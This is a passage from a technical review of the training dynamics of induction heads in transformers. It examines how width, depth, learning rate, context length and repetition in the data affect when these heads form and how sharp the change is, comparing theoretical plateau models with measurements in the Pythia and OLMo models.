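From the smallest model to the one with 6.9 billion parameters, width grows by a factor of 8 and the learning rate falls by a factor of 8.3. Their product stays within a factor of two across the whole family and shows no trend. For the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained themselves, with a learning rate of 0.0005, the product is between 0.38 and 0.51. It therefore lies between 0.31 and 0.61 for all 35 models in the regression.

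The regression's flat result comes from models whose developers had, in effect, already corrected for width, so it is weak evidence of what would happen if someone trained narrow and wide models with the same learning rate.

The table also conflicts with the simplest prediction of gradient flow, that induction heads form after a fixed value of learning rate × updates. By that measure, the model with 6.9 billion parameters trained 8.3 times more slowly than the smallest. If the smallest formed induction heads at 1 billion tokens, the larger one should have needed 8.3 billion. That difference, about three doublings, would have been visible in both the checkpoints and the regression. The prediction works only if learning rate × updates is also multiplied by width, as the argument about Adam suggests. The simpler prediction may still hold for different learning rates within one architecture.

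The match with μP is only partial. The models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters used the same learning rate, even though the second is twice as wide. If learning rate × width sets the pace, the wider model should form induction heads in about half as many updates. But width isn't the only difference, since the wider model also has fewer layers and half as many heads, and a twofold difference in timing is about the smallest the saved checkpoints could show.

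### More layers and more pairs of heads

The circuit needs only two layers. Adding more layers creates more pairs of heads that could form it, and the effect on timing depends on how those pairs interact. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied the smallest such case, an attention-only model with three layers and one head in each. The circuit can use layers 1 and 2, 1 and 3, or 2 and 3. They trained the model repeatedly, varying the initial strength of two of the possible connections, and recorded which circuit formed.

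The circuit with the strongest initial connection did not always win. The circuit in layers 1 and 3 benefited from a strong initial connection between layers 1 and 2, which it doesn't use. The circuit in layers 1 and 2 needed both its own connection and the one between layers 2 and 3 to start out strong. The researchers' explanation is that both of these circuits have their previous-token head in layer 1, so they help each other, while the circuit in layers 2 and 3 needs its previous-token head in layer 2 and competes with both. A strong initial connection between layers 2 and 3 can hold back the circuit in layers 1 and 3, which allows the one in layers 1 and 2 to win.

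Musat and colleagues asked which circuit forms, not whether a third layer makes induction heads form earlier. Their result still suggests that extra layers don't simply add independent chances for one to form. But adding heads can speed up formation when a model has few, as in the image-and-label experiment by Singh and colleagues.

A simple calculation shows how little a very large number of pairs might add. A two-layer model with 12 heads per layer has 12 × 12 = 144 possible pairs. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 780 pairs of layers and 1,600 pairs of heads for each, or about 1.25 million in all. Suppose that:

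- the initial strengths of the pairs are independent draws from the same normal distribution;
- all pairs grow by the same rule and do not affect one another;
- the strongest pair at the start forms the circuit and sets the date.

The largest of n such draws is roughly √(2 ln n) times the typical size, which is 3.2 times for the small model and 5.3 times for the large one. The large model has nearly 9,000 times as many pairs, but its strongest pair starts only 1.7 times as strong. If the typical starting size is 0.01, the wait in the two-weight model falls from 3.5 units of time for the small model to 2.9 for the large one (15%). In the three-weight model, where the wait depends much more on the starting size, it falls from 31 to 18 (42%). Either change could go unnoticed if checkpoints are a factor of two apart.

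The assumptions favor the large model. Its 1.25 million pairs come from only 1,600 heads, and each head belongs to 1,560 pairs, so the pairs' strengths can't be independent. The three-layer experiment also shows that pairs interact and that the pair that starts strongest doesn't always win.

If instead all the pairs contributed and their effects added up, the wait in the two-weight model would shorten by half the logarithm of the number of pairs. Going from 144 pairs to 1.25 million would shorten the wait by 4.5 units, nearly the whole plateau of a pair that starts at 0.01. No reduction of that size appears in the measurements. Either not all the pairs contribute, or something in the design of large models reduces each pair's contribution, as μP does on purpose.

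Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, some training recipes scale that output down as depth grows, multiplying it by 1/L or 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. Bordelon and colleagues show that with 1/√L, the weights inside each attention layer barely change in the limit of infinite depth. With 1/L, those weights do change, but training starts more slowly. In their experiments with image models using 1/L, a 64-layer model lagged behind a 4-layer one early in training, although the two ended up with similar internal representations. Such a delay could postpone induction heads even if depth makes no difference to the finished model.

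Later work has not settled how hyperparameters should scale with depth. *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) proposes rules for changing width and depth together. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether a good learning rate carries over to deeper models, except under the 1/L rule. So there is no agreed prediction for how depth affects timing, and an observed shift in timing could come from the scaling rule as easily as from the extra layers.

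Larger models might also weaken the signal for induction by memorising more. Musat and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealised two-layer model. Once the model has memorised which tokens usually go together, the gradient for induction shrinks to the fraction

r + (1 − r)v

of its former size. Here r is the share of predictions that follow a rare token, about which the model has memorised nothing, and v is the share of common tokens followed by something other than their usual partner. With r = 0.2 and v = 0.25, for example, 40% of the gradient remains. If larger models memorise more word pairs before the phase change, this would delay their induction heads and offset some of the benefit of having more heads. That step is an inference, as the proof does not vary the size of the model.

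### What a constant date rules out

The regression can rule out some versions of the theory. The next table compares Pythia 70M with Pythia 6.9B, which is 8 times as wide and has about 500,000 possible pairs of heads instead of 960. The figures are illustrative and based on the simple models, with a typical starting size of 0.01 where one is needed. The right-hand column gives the model-size exponent that would produce the same change.

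| What sets the date | Larger model compared with smaller | Implied exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate × updates | 8.3 times later | 0.46 |
| Three small parts, each weaker in proportion to 1/√width | 2.8 times later | 0.23 |
| Two small parts, each weaker in proportion to 1/√width | 23% later | 0.04 |
| Learning rate × width × updates | 4% later | 0.01 |
| Strongest pair wins, two small parts | 10% earlier | −0.02 |
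| Strongest pair wins, three small parts | 29% earlier | −0.07 |

The first two rows fall outside the measured interval of −0.130 to 0.125, which is strong evidence against the first explanation but weaker evidence against the second. Most runs in the regression differ in depth and hardly at all in width, so a single exponent for size could understate a real effect of width. The net effect could also fall within the interval if both explanations held, with three weak parts delaying induction heads in the larger model and its extra heads making them form earlier.

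The other four rows all fit, even though their predictions differ on whether larger models should be earlier or later. Constancy therefore supports one claim, that the pace of learning depends on the learning rate relative to the width. The corrected version of gradient flow predicts that the Pythia models change together, which gradient flow alone does not. This support is limited because the correction was chosen here after seeing the data, and because the theorems about induction heads do not cover Adam.

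Constant timing across model sizes is much weaker evidence for the central idea of a slow escape from a plateau. The plateau models are compatible with no change in timing, a modest delay or a modest head start in larger models, depending on how many parts begin small and how the heads interact. A theory with no plateau, in which every model needs a certain number of good updates to learn to copy, would fit the same timing equally well.

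## Whether longer contexts and repeated text bring induction heads earlier

Theoretical and measured results differ more on context length than on any other factor that affects the timing. In one solvable model, doubling the context length quadruples the time an induction head takes to form. In language models, induction heads form earlier with longer contexts, after 20,300 updates with 64 tokens but after 2,870 with 2,048. Both results hold in their own settings, but a longer context changes different things in each.

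### A wait that grows with the square of the context

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* trains a model on sequences of n pairs, each an item followed by its label. One of the items then appears again, and the model has to output its label. Only this final prediction counts towards the loss. Items and labels are new random vectors in every sequence, so memorising them doesn't help. The network has two attention layers with one head each, followed by a linear layer. To simplify the algebra, each attention layer appends its output to the position's vector instead of adding it.

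If each item is a vector of D numbers, this network has 28D² weights, or 7,168 for D = 16. The researchers prove that 19 numbers are enough to describe all the weights throughout training, if the weights start at zero and every update uses the whole distribution of data. The proof relies on symmetry. Rotating all the items leaves the distribution unchanged, so it also leaves the average gradient unchanged. The same is true for the labels and the vectors that mark positions. The only blocks of weights with this symmetry are multiples of the identity matrix and, for positions, of a fixed matrix that links each item to its label. Weights of zero have this form, and every update preserves it.

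When the researchers trained the network with ordinary random batches, only three of the 19 numbers grew large. These were the strengths of previous-token attention, matching and copying, which correspond to a, b and c in the three-weight model. Training these three alone gave almost the same loss curve, but the loss dropped slightly earlier.

The researchers then follow a, b and c under gradient flow. They assume that all the vectors are perpendicular and that the final item always repeats the item in the last pair. The three parts develop in a fixed order:

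1. **Copying** takes a time proportional to n. Untrained attention returns the average of everything in the list, and the right label makes up 1/(2n) of it. Copying this average is slightly better than predicting nothing.
2. **Matching** takes a time proportional to n². The first layer also averages earlier tokens, so the right label's position already holds a trace of its item, but this trace is only about 1/(2n) as strong as the item itself. Attending slightly more to that position changes the output by another factor of about 1/(2n).
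3. **Previous-token attention** comes last, also after a time proportional to n², because its gradient has to pass through matching.

The three-weight model would never start to learn if every weight were zero, but this network can, because its untrained attention passes on a little of every item in the list. In a longer list, the right answer is a smaller share of what gets passed on, so learning starts from a weaker signal. Context length therefore has the role that the initial size e had earlier.

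The theorem counts a part as present once its strength passes ½, which is a low bar. A previous-token strength of ½ makes the head attend to the preceding item only 1.65 times as much as to any other token. But the square law also holds for a working head. In long lists, c settles near 1 early on, a stays close to b²/2, and matching grows at the speed

db/dt = e^(b²/2) / (2n²).

The growth feeds on itself, and b would become infinite after a time of 2n² × √(π/2), or about 2.5n². In the full equations, the softmax ends this runaway growth once the head works. On the way, b passes ½ at about 0.96n² and a at about 1.7n². All of these times quadruple when the list doubles. (This calculation is an illustration and does not come from the paper.)

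Each attention pattern that the model still has to learn seems to contribute one factor of n to the wait, which would explain the square. In the equations, if the previous-token head is complete from the start, b grows at a speed proportional to 1/n, and the wait is proportional to n. Wang and colleagues proved the same dependence on context length for a network trained in that order.

The researchers checked the timing in simulations that trained only the three numbers and kept the theorem's other assumptions. They also trained a standard two-layer attention-only transformer with a variant of Adam and found the same simple structure in its weights, but all its sequences had 17 tokens. These results confirm the mathematics but don't show that ordinary transformers follow the square law.

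### One attention pattern or two

In *The emergence of sparse attention* (2025), Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues studied a simpler model with only one pattern to learn. Its input is a sequence of C random vectors, each with d numbers, and the correct output is a fixed linear function of the last vector. The model learns an attention score for each position and a matrix that turns the attended vector into an output.

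Two numbers describe its progress: the strength w of the right matrix, and the amount Δ by which the last position's score exceeds the others. Both start at zero. If A is the attention paid to the last position, then early in training

dw/dt ≈ A/√d and dΔ/dt ≈ Aw/√d.

Attention starts at A = 1/C, so w grows slowly, and Δ can't grow until w has. Later each speeds up the other. Zucchet and colleagues approximate the plateau by √d × C/2 times a logarithm. If one also allows for A growing like e^Δ/C, Δ stays close to w²/2, and w obeys the equation given above for matching, with √d × C in place of 2n². The wait is then about 1.25 × √d × C, without the logarithm. This is again an illustration, but it agrees well with the simulations of Zucchet and colleagues, who fitted

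plateau = 1.51 × C^0.99 × d^0.49 / R^0.99.

Here R is the number of copies of the relevant vector in the sequence. With C = 512, d = 64 and R = 1, the fit gives about 5,600 units of time and the calculation gives 5,100.

Actual transformers were less predictable. When the relevant vector was in a random position, a two-layer transformer trained with Adam had a plateau whose length was proportional to C^0.80 × d^1.29. The optimiser mattered more than the size of the model. In a one-layer, one-head transformer, the exponent for sequence length was 1.07 with stochastic gradient descent and 0.57 with Adam, and Adam was up to almost a hundred times faster on hard versions of the task. At the same learning rate, doubling the number of heads lengthened the plateau by about 12%, and doubling the number of layers lengthened it by about 4%.

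Zucchet and colleagues then tested a task that does need an induction head. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens and ends with the first token of one pair, and the model must give the second. The number of updates needed to reach 5% accuracy grew with the number of pairs to the power 2.25 and with the vocabulary size to the power 0.79. They suggest that the first exponent is so high because the model must learn two attention patterns together, each adding to the exponent. That fits the square law. However, they chose each setting's learning rate from three values spanning a factor of ten, because harder versions needed lower rates, so some of the growth could come from the lower rates rather than the task.

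### The opposite result in language models

Aoyama and colleagues varied the context length of their two-layer language model from 4 to 2,048 tokens, with 16 sequences per update. Contexts of 4, 8 and 16 tokens produced no induction heads. A head with only four tokens in context will often attend strongly to the right one by chance, so the researchers simulated random attention to find the prefix-matching score a head would need to stand out. No head reached these thresholds, which were 0.72, 0.35 and 0.16 for the three lengths, respectively.

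Too little training can't explain this, because with 16-token contexts a billion tokens last for 3.9 million updates, about a hundred times the number the fitted law predicts would be needed. Short contexts can evidently prevent induction heads from forming, not just delay them.

Above that limit, longer contexts reduced the number of updates needed. Going from 64 to 2,048 tokens cut it by a factor of seven, whereas the square law would have multiplied it by about a thousand. The next table shows the effect of doubling the context in each setting. The factors are calculated from the published exponents, and the last column assumes that the number of sequences per update stays the same.

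| Setting | Change in updates | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Item–label task, theorem | 4 times as many | 8 times as many |
| One attention pattern, simulated toy model | 2 times as many | 4 times as many |
| One attention pattern, two-layer transformer with Adam | 1.7 times as many | 3.5 times as many |
| Pairs of tokens, transformer with Adam | 4.8 times as many | 9.5 times as many |
| Language models, fitted law | 0.65 times as many | 1.3 times as many |

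Every setting shows a delay when training is measured in tokens instead of updates, but the delay is still about six times smaller in the fitted law than in the theorem.

### Tokens, repeated pairs and distractors

Aoyama and colleagues propose that both results are right because a longer context gives the model more tokens per update, contains more repeated word pairs, and makes the right token harder to find among the others. In the artificial tasks, every added pair is a distractor, and the number of useful matches stays the same. In language, a longer context is also more likely to contain something to copy.

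The extra tokens can't be the whole explanation, because then doubling the context would have the same effect as doubling the batch size. The fitted exponents are 0.62 for context length and 0.37 for batch size, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. Pythia's different training text is unlikely to explain the gap, because the context exponent was still 0.59 when the researchers fitted the law to six settings of their own small model.

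Repeated pairs could account for the rest. In the web text used for these runs, the share of tokens that complete a repeated pair rises from about 1.2% in 64-token sequences to 8.9% in 2,048-token ones. If the wait were inversely proportional to this share, the number of updates would change as follows:

| Change in context | Growth in repeated pairs | Expected reduction in updates | Measured reduction |
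|---|---|---|---|
| 64 to 256 tokens | 2.4 times | 2.4 times | 3.0 times |
| 256 to 1,024 tokens | 2.1 times | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| 1,024 to 2,048 tokens | 1.4 times | 1.4 times | 1.1 times |

The shares are products of published averages, so the table is only a rough illustration. Repetition alone comes close to the measured pattern, but the batch-size runs show that extra tokens also help. Something must therefore offset part of the combined gain, especially in the longest contexts, and distractors are an obvious candidate.

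Even so, distractors should matter less in language than in the item–label task. A language model makes a prediction at every position, so a 2,048-token sequence also contains predictions with only 50 or 100 earlier tokens to search. Suppose the signal at position j is proportional to 1/j², as the theorem would suggest for a list of that length. The average signal over a context of length C is then proportional to 1/C, so doubling the context would double the time until induction heads form instead of quadrupling it. Words also tend to recur in clusters. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* suggests that this shortens the "effective" context by bringing matching items closer together.

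The most direct evidence for distractors comes from an appendix by Aoyama and colleagues. In runs with 128 sequences per update and contexts from 64 to 4,096 tokens, induction heads emerged later again at the longest contexts. The researchers suggest that the first two benefits had levelled off, leaving the harder search as the main effect. They call this only a plausible account and say the reversal may not occur in other settings.

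The learning rate offers another explanation, because runs with longer contexts had fewer updates and so their rate fell sooner. If induction heads always needed the equivalent of 900 updates at the full rate, and the rate fell to zero along a cosine curve, they would emerge after about 910 updates with 1,024-token contexts, 950 with 2,048 and 1,280 with 4,096. These figures are illustrative, but they show that the schedule could produce a reversal even if distractors had no effect. Training with different context lengths but the same number of updates and the same schedule would distinguish the two explanations.

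*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found a similarly mixed pattern in an unrelated task. Its models learned to predict cellular automata, which are rows of cells that change according to fixed rules. Lengthening the sequence of states did not always lengthen the initial plateau, but very long sequences did. Changing the number of rules or colours mostly did not affect it. This supports the idea that longer sequences can have opposing effects on the wait, though it doesn't show what those effects are in language.

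### Whether repetition moves the start or only the slope

In the toy model of Zucchet and colleagues, repetition clearly shortens the wait. If the relevant vector appears R times in a sequence, untrained attention already gives it R times as much weight, and the plateau is R times shorter. Repeating the same vector in many *different* sequences also helps. The model quickly learns the right output for that vector, which strengthens attention to the right position, and the better attention then speeds up learning for all other vectors. If the repeated vector appears in a share p of sequences, the plateau shrinks by a factor of about

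√(p²d + (1 − p)²).

With d = 256 and p = 0.25, that is a factor of four.

In the task with pairs of tokens, repeating the relevant pair within a sequence also made the ability emerge up to four times sooner, and asking about the same two tokens more often made it emerge up to twice as soon. With too much repetition, however, the model could do well by choosing the most frequent answer in the sequence. This strategy failed on test sequences without repetition, although accuracy on them sometimes began to rise late in training.

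The language-model experiment had a different result. Aoyama and colleagues kept the batch size and context length fixed and selected natural text so that 30% to 100% of passages contained at least one repeated word pair. At 30%, no induction heads formed. From 40% upwards, more repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply and end higher, but had no statistically significant effect on when the rise began. Batch size changed when the rise began but had no clear effect on its slope, while context length changed both. The researchers conclude that the number of tokens per update determines when the rise begins, and the rate of repetition determines how steep it is.

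The result on the start of induction head formation does not establish that repetition has no effect. Across seven runs, the rank correlation between repetition and the emergence point was −0.64 (p = 0.12). More repetition tended to go with earlier emergence, but seven runs are too few to establish a correlation of that size. The conclusion of no effect also fits poorly with the different exponents for context length and batch size in the fitted law.

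The two studies also measured timing differently. Zucchet and colleagues recorded when accuracy passed 5%, whereas Aoyama and colleagues looked for the point where the score begins to climb. A slower climb delays the 5% mark even if it starts at the same time. The studies also differed in how they varied repetition. One added copies within a sequence, which makes the right answer easier to find, and the other selected passages, which changes how often the text contains an answer.

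This result at best partly supports the theory that signal strength sets the wait before induction heads form. In the two-weight model, a signal 2.5 times weaker makes both the plateau and the rise 2.5 times longer. Cutting the share of passages with a repeated pair from 100% to 40% should weaken the signal by about that much. The slower rise fits the theory, but the rise should also have started about 2.5 times later, and the runs show no clear sign of such a large delay.

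### How much repetition a model needs

To find out when induction heads form at all, Aoyama and colleagues separated two properties of repeated text:

- **Frequency, P(A),** is the share of tokens that have already appeared in the same sequence.
- **Reliability, P(B),** is the probability that such a token is followed by the same token as before.

In the sequence A B C D E F A B E F, four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these four, the second A and the second E, are followed by the same token as the first time, so the reliability is 0.5.

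The researchers trained 60 two-layer models on sequences of 64 tokens, which they generated from the word-pair statistics of real web pages with a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens. In the second half of each sequence, they controlled how often tokens recurred (frequency) and how often their successors did (reliability). They trained one model for each combination of ten frequencies from 0.01 to 0.9 and six reliabilities from 0.1 to 0.9.

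Reliability mattered more than frequency. No model formed induction heads at a reliability of 0.1, however often tokens recurred. Models did form them at a frequency of 0.1, as long as reliability was 0.3 or more. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 gives the same number of repeated pairs as the reverse combination, but only the first produces induction heads. This makes sense because copying can also produce wrong predictions. Copying the earlier successor would be right at 9% of positions in both cases, but wrong at 1% in the first and 81% in the second.

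The researchers summarised the grid with a smooth curve for the best head's prefix-matching score. The boundary is where the predicted score is one half:

P(B) = 0.156 × P(A)^−0.378.

The reliability has to be about 0.16 at a frequency of 0.9, 0.37 at 0.1, and 0.89 at 0.01. The model with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 formed induction heads despite lying slightly below this boundary, so the boundary isn't a strict limit.

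The boundary also doesn't carry over to natural text. In 64-token sequences of the web text used for the main runs, the average frequency is 0.17 and the average reliability is 0.07. The boundary would require a reliability of about 0.30, yet models trained on this text do form induction heads. Even at 2,048 tokens, the reliability is 0.17, below the required 0.20. A likely reason is that every token in the generated text had the same chance of repeating its successor. In real text, names and fixed phrases repeat very reliably while common words do not, and an average hides this difference. Aoyama and colleagues leave open how well uniform repetition represents natural language.

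Near the boundary, other properties of the text matter too. The researchers generated text from nine artificial languages, each with three combinations of frequency and reliability. None of the languages produced induction heads when both were 0.1, but all six in which each word affected the next did when both were 0.9. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, only one language produced them. It had a few very common words and many rare ones, as natural language does, and its words fell into groups with similar successors. In languages without any dependence between neighbouring words, the result varied with the measure, because heads had low prefix-matching scores but some still raised the probability of the right token.

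In the simplest plateau models, even a very weak signal eventually builds the circuit, so these models don't explain why there would be a minimum amount of repetition. Weight decay could create such a minimum. Two small weights would grow only if the signal increased them at a faster rate than decay shrank them. The runs on natural text used a learning rate of 0.0005 and a weight decay of 0.1. In the version of Adam usually used for language models, decay alone would shrink a weight by about 63% over 20,000 updates at the full learning rate, and induction heads took 20,300 updates to emerge with 64-token contexts. Decay could plausibly stop a slightly weaker signal from ever building the circuit. This explanation is an inference, and it predicts a much longer wait just above the minimum, which the seven repetition runs do not clearly show. Repeating those runs without weight decay would test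 it.

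## How sharp the change is

The full-scale models of 2022 trained on 400 billion tokens, so a change between 2.5 and 5 billion takes up less than 1% of the width of a plot of the whole run. Almost any change that short would look abrupt on such a plot. A better measure of sharpness is the length of the rise divided by the length of training before it, where a smaller ratio means a sharper change. For a window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, both lengths are 2.5 billion tokens, so the ratio is 1.

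### The rise compared with the wait

In the two-weight model, the product of the weights takes ½ ln 81 units of time to go from 10% to 90% of its final value. If the product starts at u₀, it takes about ½ ln(1/(9u₀)) to reach 10%. These two times are equal when u₀ = 1/729, which means each weight starts at 1/27, or about 0.037, which is not an extreme value. The next table gives the ratio of the two times for other starting sizes. Like this section's other calculations from these models, it is an illustration and does not come from any paper.

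| Parts that have to grow | Starting size of each | Wait until 10% | Rise from 10% to 90% | Rise ÷ wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Two | 0.037 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Two | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 | 0.6 |
| Three | 0.25 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Three | 0.1 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Three | 0.01 | 98 | 2.0 | 0.02 |

A ratio of 1 therefore needs no special mechanism. It also does little to distinguish between theories, because two weights starting at 0.037 and three starting at 0.25 both produce it. It is evidence against three weights that all start at 0.01, which would give a far sharper change than anyone has reported for induction heads. A rise only a tenth as long as the wait would have been more informative, because two weights would have to start at about 10⁻¹⁰ to produce it, while three could start at 0.045.

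The observed ratio is uncertain. Olsson and colleagues give a range of 1 to 3 billion tokens for their small models, so the rise lasts twice as long as the wait before it, a ratio of 2. Correcting for learning-rate warm-up makes the change look even more gradual. If progress is proportional to the learning rate, and the rate increased linearly from zero over the first 1.5 billion tokens, that range is equivalent to 0.33 to 2.25 billion tokens at the full rate, and the rise lasts almost six times as long as the wait.

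These ranges may make the rise look longer than it is. A range that covers several models is wider than the rise in any one of them, and the snapshots of the full-scale models are so far apart that a much shorter rise could fit between two of them. A single model with closely spaced snapshots would avoid both problems. The two-layer model in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* comes closer to this, and it formed induction heads between 8,500 and 17,000 updates, which again gives a ratio of 1.

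### What makes the slope steeper

Aoyama and colleagues measured how steeply the score rises using the same fitted lines they used to find the emergence point. Their slopes appear to be per tenfold increase in updates, because the axis of their plot is marked up to 2.5. The score never exceeds 1 and takes hundreds or thousands of updates to rise, so its slope per update would be far smaller.

If so, the slope is close to the measure of sharpness used here. At a slope of 2.5, for example, the score would climb from 0 to 0.75 while the number of updates doubled, so the rise would take as many updates as came before it.

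The slope showed no clear link with batch size (rank correlation 0.29, p = 0.49), even though smaller batches delayed the start of the rise. The rise must therefore have lengthened roughly in proportion to the wait before it. This happens in the two-weight model when something slows the growth of both weights by the same factor, as gradient noise might under Adam. If smaller batches instead made the circuit weaker at the start, the wait in the model would lengthen but the rise would not.

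Every increase in context length made the rise steeper. More repetition also made it steeper, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (p = 0.002), but in these runs it did not clearly change when the rise started. The two-weight model predicts the opposite on this scale, with a stronger signal making the rise start earlier but leaving its slope unchanged.

More repetition also gave the best head a higher final score, which may partly explain the steeper slope, because a curve that climbs twice as high over the same stretch of training is twice as steep. Repetition may therefore produce stronger induction heads without making them form any faster. Dividing each slope by the final score would separate the two effects.

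The height also matters when comparing batch sizes, because larger batches left the best head with a lower score at the end of training. The slopes for these runs are also rough estimates. With a batch size of 512 and a context length of 1,024, the rise began after about 426 million tokens, and only six snapshots cover the rest of training.

### Several heads under one curve

A smooth curve for a whole model can hide several separate changes. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) reports this in the two-layer model whose induction heads formed between 8,500 and 17,000 updates. The model has about three million parameters and eight heads per layer, and ends up with two induction heads.

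The researchers tracked each head with a measure called the local learning coefficient. They estimate it by making many small random changes to the weights and recording how much the loss tends to rise. The coefficient is high when few changes are harmless, which suggests that the weights hold a lot of information the model needs. Their refined version changes one head's weights at a time and can measure the loss on a chosen kind of text, such as computer code.

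On code, one induction head's coefficient peaked several thousand updates after the other's. As a check, Wang and colleagues replaced one head's output with its average and measured the remaining in-context learning score. The two heads' contributions to the score also developed at different times. The later head was more involved in patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code, and the earlier one in ordinary text.

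The gap of several thousand updates is a large part of the 8,500-update phase change, so each head may change more sharply than the model does. Suppose two equally important heads each follow the two-weight curve, with their midpoints 2 units of time apart. Each takes 2.2 units to rise from 10% to 90%, but their average takes 3.4. A large model has many more heads that could form at different times, so its in-context learning score could rise slowly even if every head changed quickly. The best head's prefix-matching score would not reflect the heads that formed later.

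The set of heads also keeps changing after the rise. In the study of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE described earlier, Xu tested every head separately at each checkpoint. Xu then compared the heads that passed at the first checkpoint that had any induction heads to those that passed at the end of training. Of all the heads in either group, only about a third were in both.

In OLMo, the set of induction heads changed only because new heads joined, while OLMoE and Pythia also lost strong ones. In OLMoE's first published checkpoint, the two strongest induction heads gave the right token 165 and 156 times the average attention. By the end of training, the first had fallen to 3 times the average and the second to the average. One of Pythia's two leading heads fell from 164 times the average to about 50, the threshold for counting as an induction head, while a head that initially fell below the threshold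 reached 113.

To see whether these heads still mattered, Xu removed them and measured accuracy at completing a repeated pair of random tokens:

- **Pythia.** Removing the three heads that dropped out cost 10.2 percentage points when they had just formed, but nothing at the end of training. They had become attention sinks, heads that put most of their attention on the first token and contribute little.
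- **OLMoE.** Removing the heads that dropped out still cost 4.0 points at the end. The strongest of them had switched to attending to the earlier copy of the current token instead of the token after it. Another head that had attended to earlier copies throughout, and was never an induction head by this test, also proved necessary.

At the end of training, the models got only about 4 to 5% of these test items right, so a loss of 3 or 4 points is most of their accuracy. But each model was trained only once, and which heads drop out probably depends on the random start.

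The OLMoE result shows that a head's induction score can fall when the head takes on a different role in the same process. Tracing the final induction heads back through training can also date the change too late, because other heads may have performed induction earlier. The highest score of any head is better for dating the original change, but it can stay high while one head replaces another.

Attention sinks spread through these models in a separate change, which also shows how wide checkpoint spacing can make a rise look sharp. In OLMo, the share of heads that were sinks rose from 7% at 117 billion tokens to 70% at 264 billion, between two neighbouring checkpoints. Most of the rise therefore took at most 147 billion tokens, about 1.3 times the training that came before it, which is no sharper than the 2022 window for induction heads. Xu calls this a sharp phase transition and contrasts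 it with a gradual rise in Pythia and OLMoE, but the OLMo checkpoints are too far apart to show that the change was sharp.

### Copying over long distances

Some heads that copy from context become common much later than the phase change. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, counted "retrieval heads" in 45 checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, from 84 billion to 3,859 billion training tokens. In each trial, the model had to retrieve a random passphrase hidden in a long passage from a book. A head counts as a retrieval head if, when the model must answer, the head's strongest attention falls on the passphrase in more than 10% of trials.

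The count stayed near 100 until about 2,014 billion tokens, then rose sharply to between 300 and 449. That rise came after about 800 times as many tokens as the start of the 2022 window for induction heads. Similarly, in Lv and colleagues' demanding copying test, accuracy surged long after the in-context learning score had settled.

An induction head responds to a token that has appeared before, while a retrieval head finds the answer to a question somewhere in the text. Bayram doesn't claim that the two groups contain the same heads. The roughly 100 retrieval heads in the first checkpoint may include induction heads that formed much earlier, but no checkpoint is early enough to show this.

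If the late increase took place between two neighbouring checkpoints, it would be very sharp, because neighbouring checkpoints are on average 86 billion tokens apart, about 4% of the wait before the increase. But counting heads above a threshold can make a change look sharper than it is. If 200 heads rise slowly together, the count can triple within a short time as they cross the threshold, even though no head changes much.

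The count also appears unstable. It fell to 112 at one later checkpoint, then returned to its previous level. In a separate part of the same study, the finished OLMo-2-7B model had only 87 retrieval heads, fewer than the earliest checkpoints. The model relies on those 87 for the passphrase test, since disabling them reduced accuracy from 100% to zero, while disabling 87 other heads had no effect. But the low final number makes it hard to know whether the rise after two trillion tokens was a lasting change in how the model retrieves information. Bayram describes the rise as abrupt but does not claim a formal phase transition, and the evidence comes from one training run.

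### Looking for progress before the rise

If induction heads emerge through a slow escape from a plateau, their parts should strengthen before the prefix-matching score rises much. The even spread of influential examples in *Mechanistic Data Attribution* is consistent with this, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The method estimates how giving one training example slightly more weight would change a head's ability to promote the right token in repeated random text.

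The analysis scores each example against the model's weights at a given point in training. If the training text is well shuffled, repetitive examples will be spread evenly through it, and so will high scores, whether the model builds the circuit gradually or all at once. This would also explain why examples from after the change seemed just as influential as earlier ones. The analysis covers only the stretch of training around when the heads form, so it can't show how much progress the model made in its first few hundred updates.

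Retraining experiments on Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters give more direct evidence about what controls the speed of the rise. The researchers identified the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, and either ignored or duplicated them. Ignoring these examples delayed or weakened the rise, while duplicating them sped it up. Doing the same to random examples had almost no effect. The models reached similar final scores with or without the changes.

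The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML, LaTeX or the same few letters repeated. In the smallest model, the top 10% contributed up to half of the total influence. The two-weight model predicts that if ignoring these examples halves the signal for induction, the remaining growth will take twice as long but reach the same level. This is roughly what happened.

The heads kept developing when the researchers masked a random 95% of the examples, and the batch-size law of Aoyama and colleagues helps to explain why. Under that law, a batch 20 times smaller needs about three times as many updates, so the heads should have developed at perhaps a third of their usual speed. We would expect this result if most batches change the model's weights in a similar direction.

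Hidden progress during the plateau is visible only inside the model. Xu measured how many independent directions a head's output uses across many test sequences. For the head in Pythia 1B that became its strongest induction head, this number rose from 2.6 at 0.13 billion training tokens to 27 at 0.54 billion. At that point, the head's attention to the correct token was still below average.

The head had therefore changed well before it became an induction head. But the same measure rises in heads that develop other functions, and in this head it fell to 13 before rising again, so it isn't a direct measure of progress towards induction. Edelman and colleagues predicted the temporary preference for odd distances, then saw it in transformers shortly before the switch. This is more specific evidence, but it comes from an artificial task with only a few different tokens.

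### When the best solution itself changes

In the plateau models, an induction head would lower the loss from the start of training but takes a long time to form. Lavie and colleagues propose a rival theory in which the most probable solution itself switches once there is enough training data.

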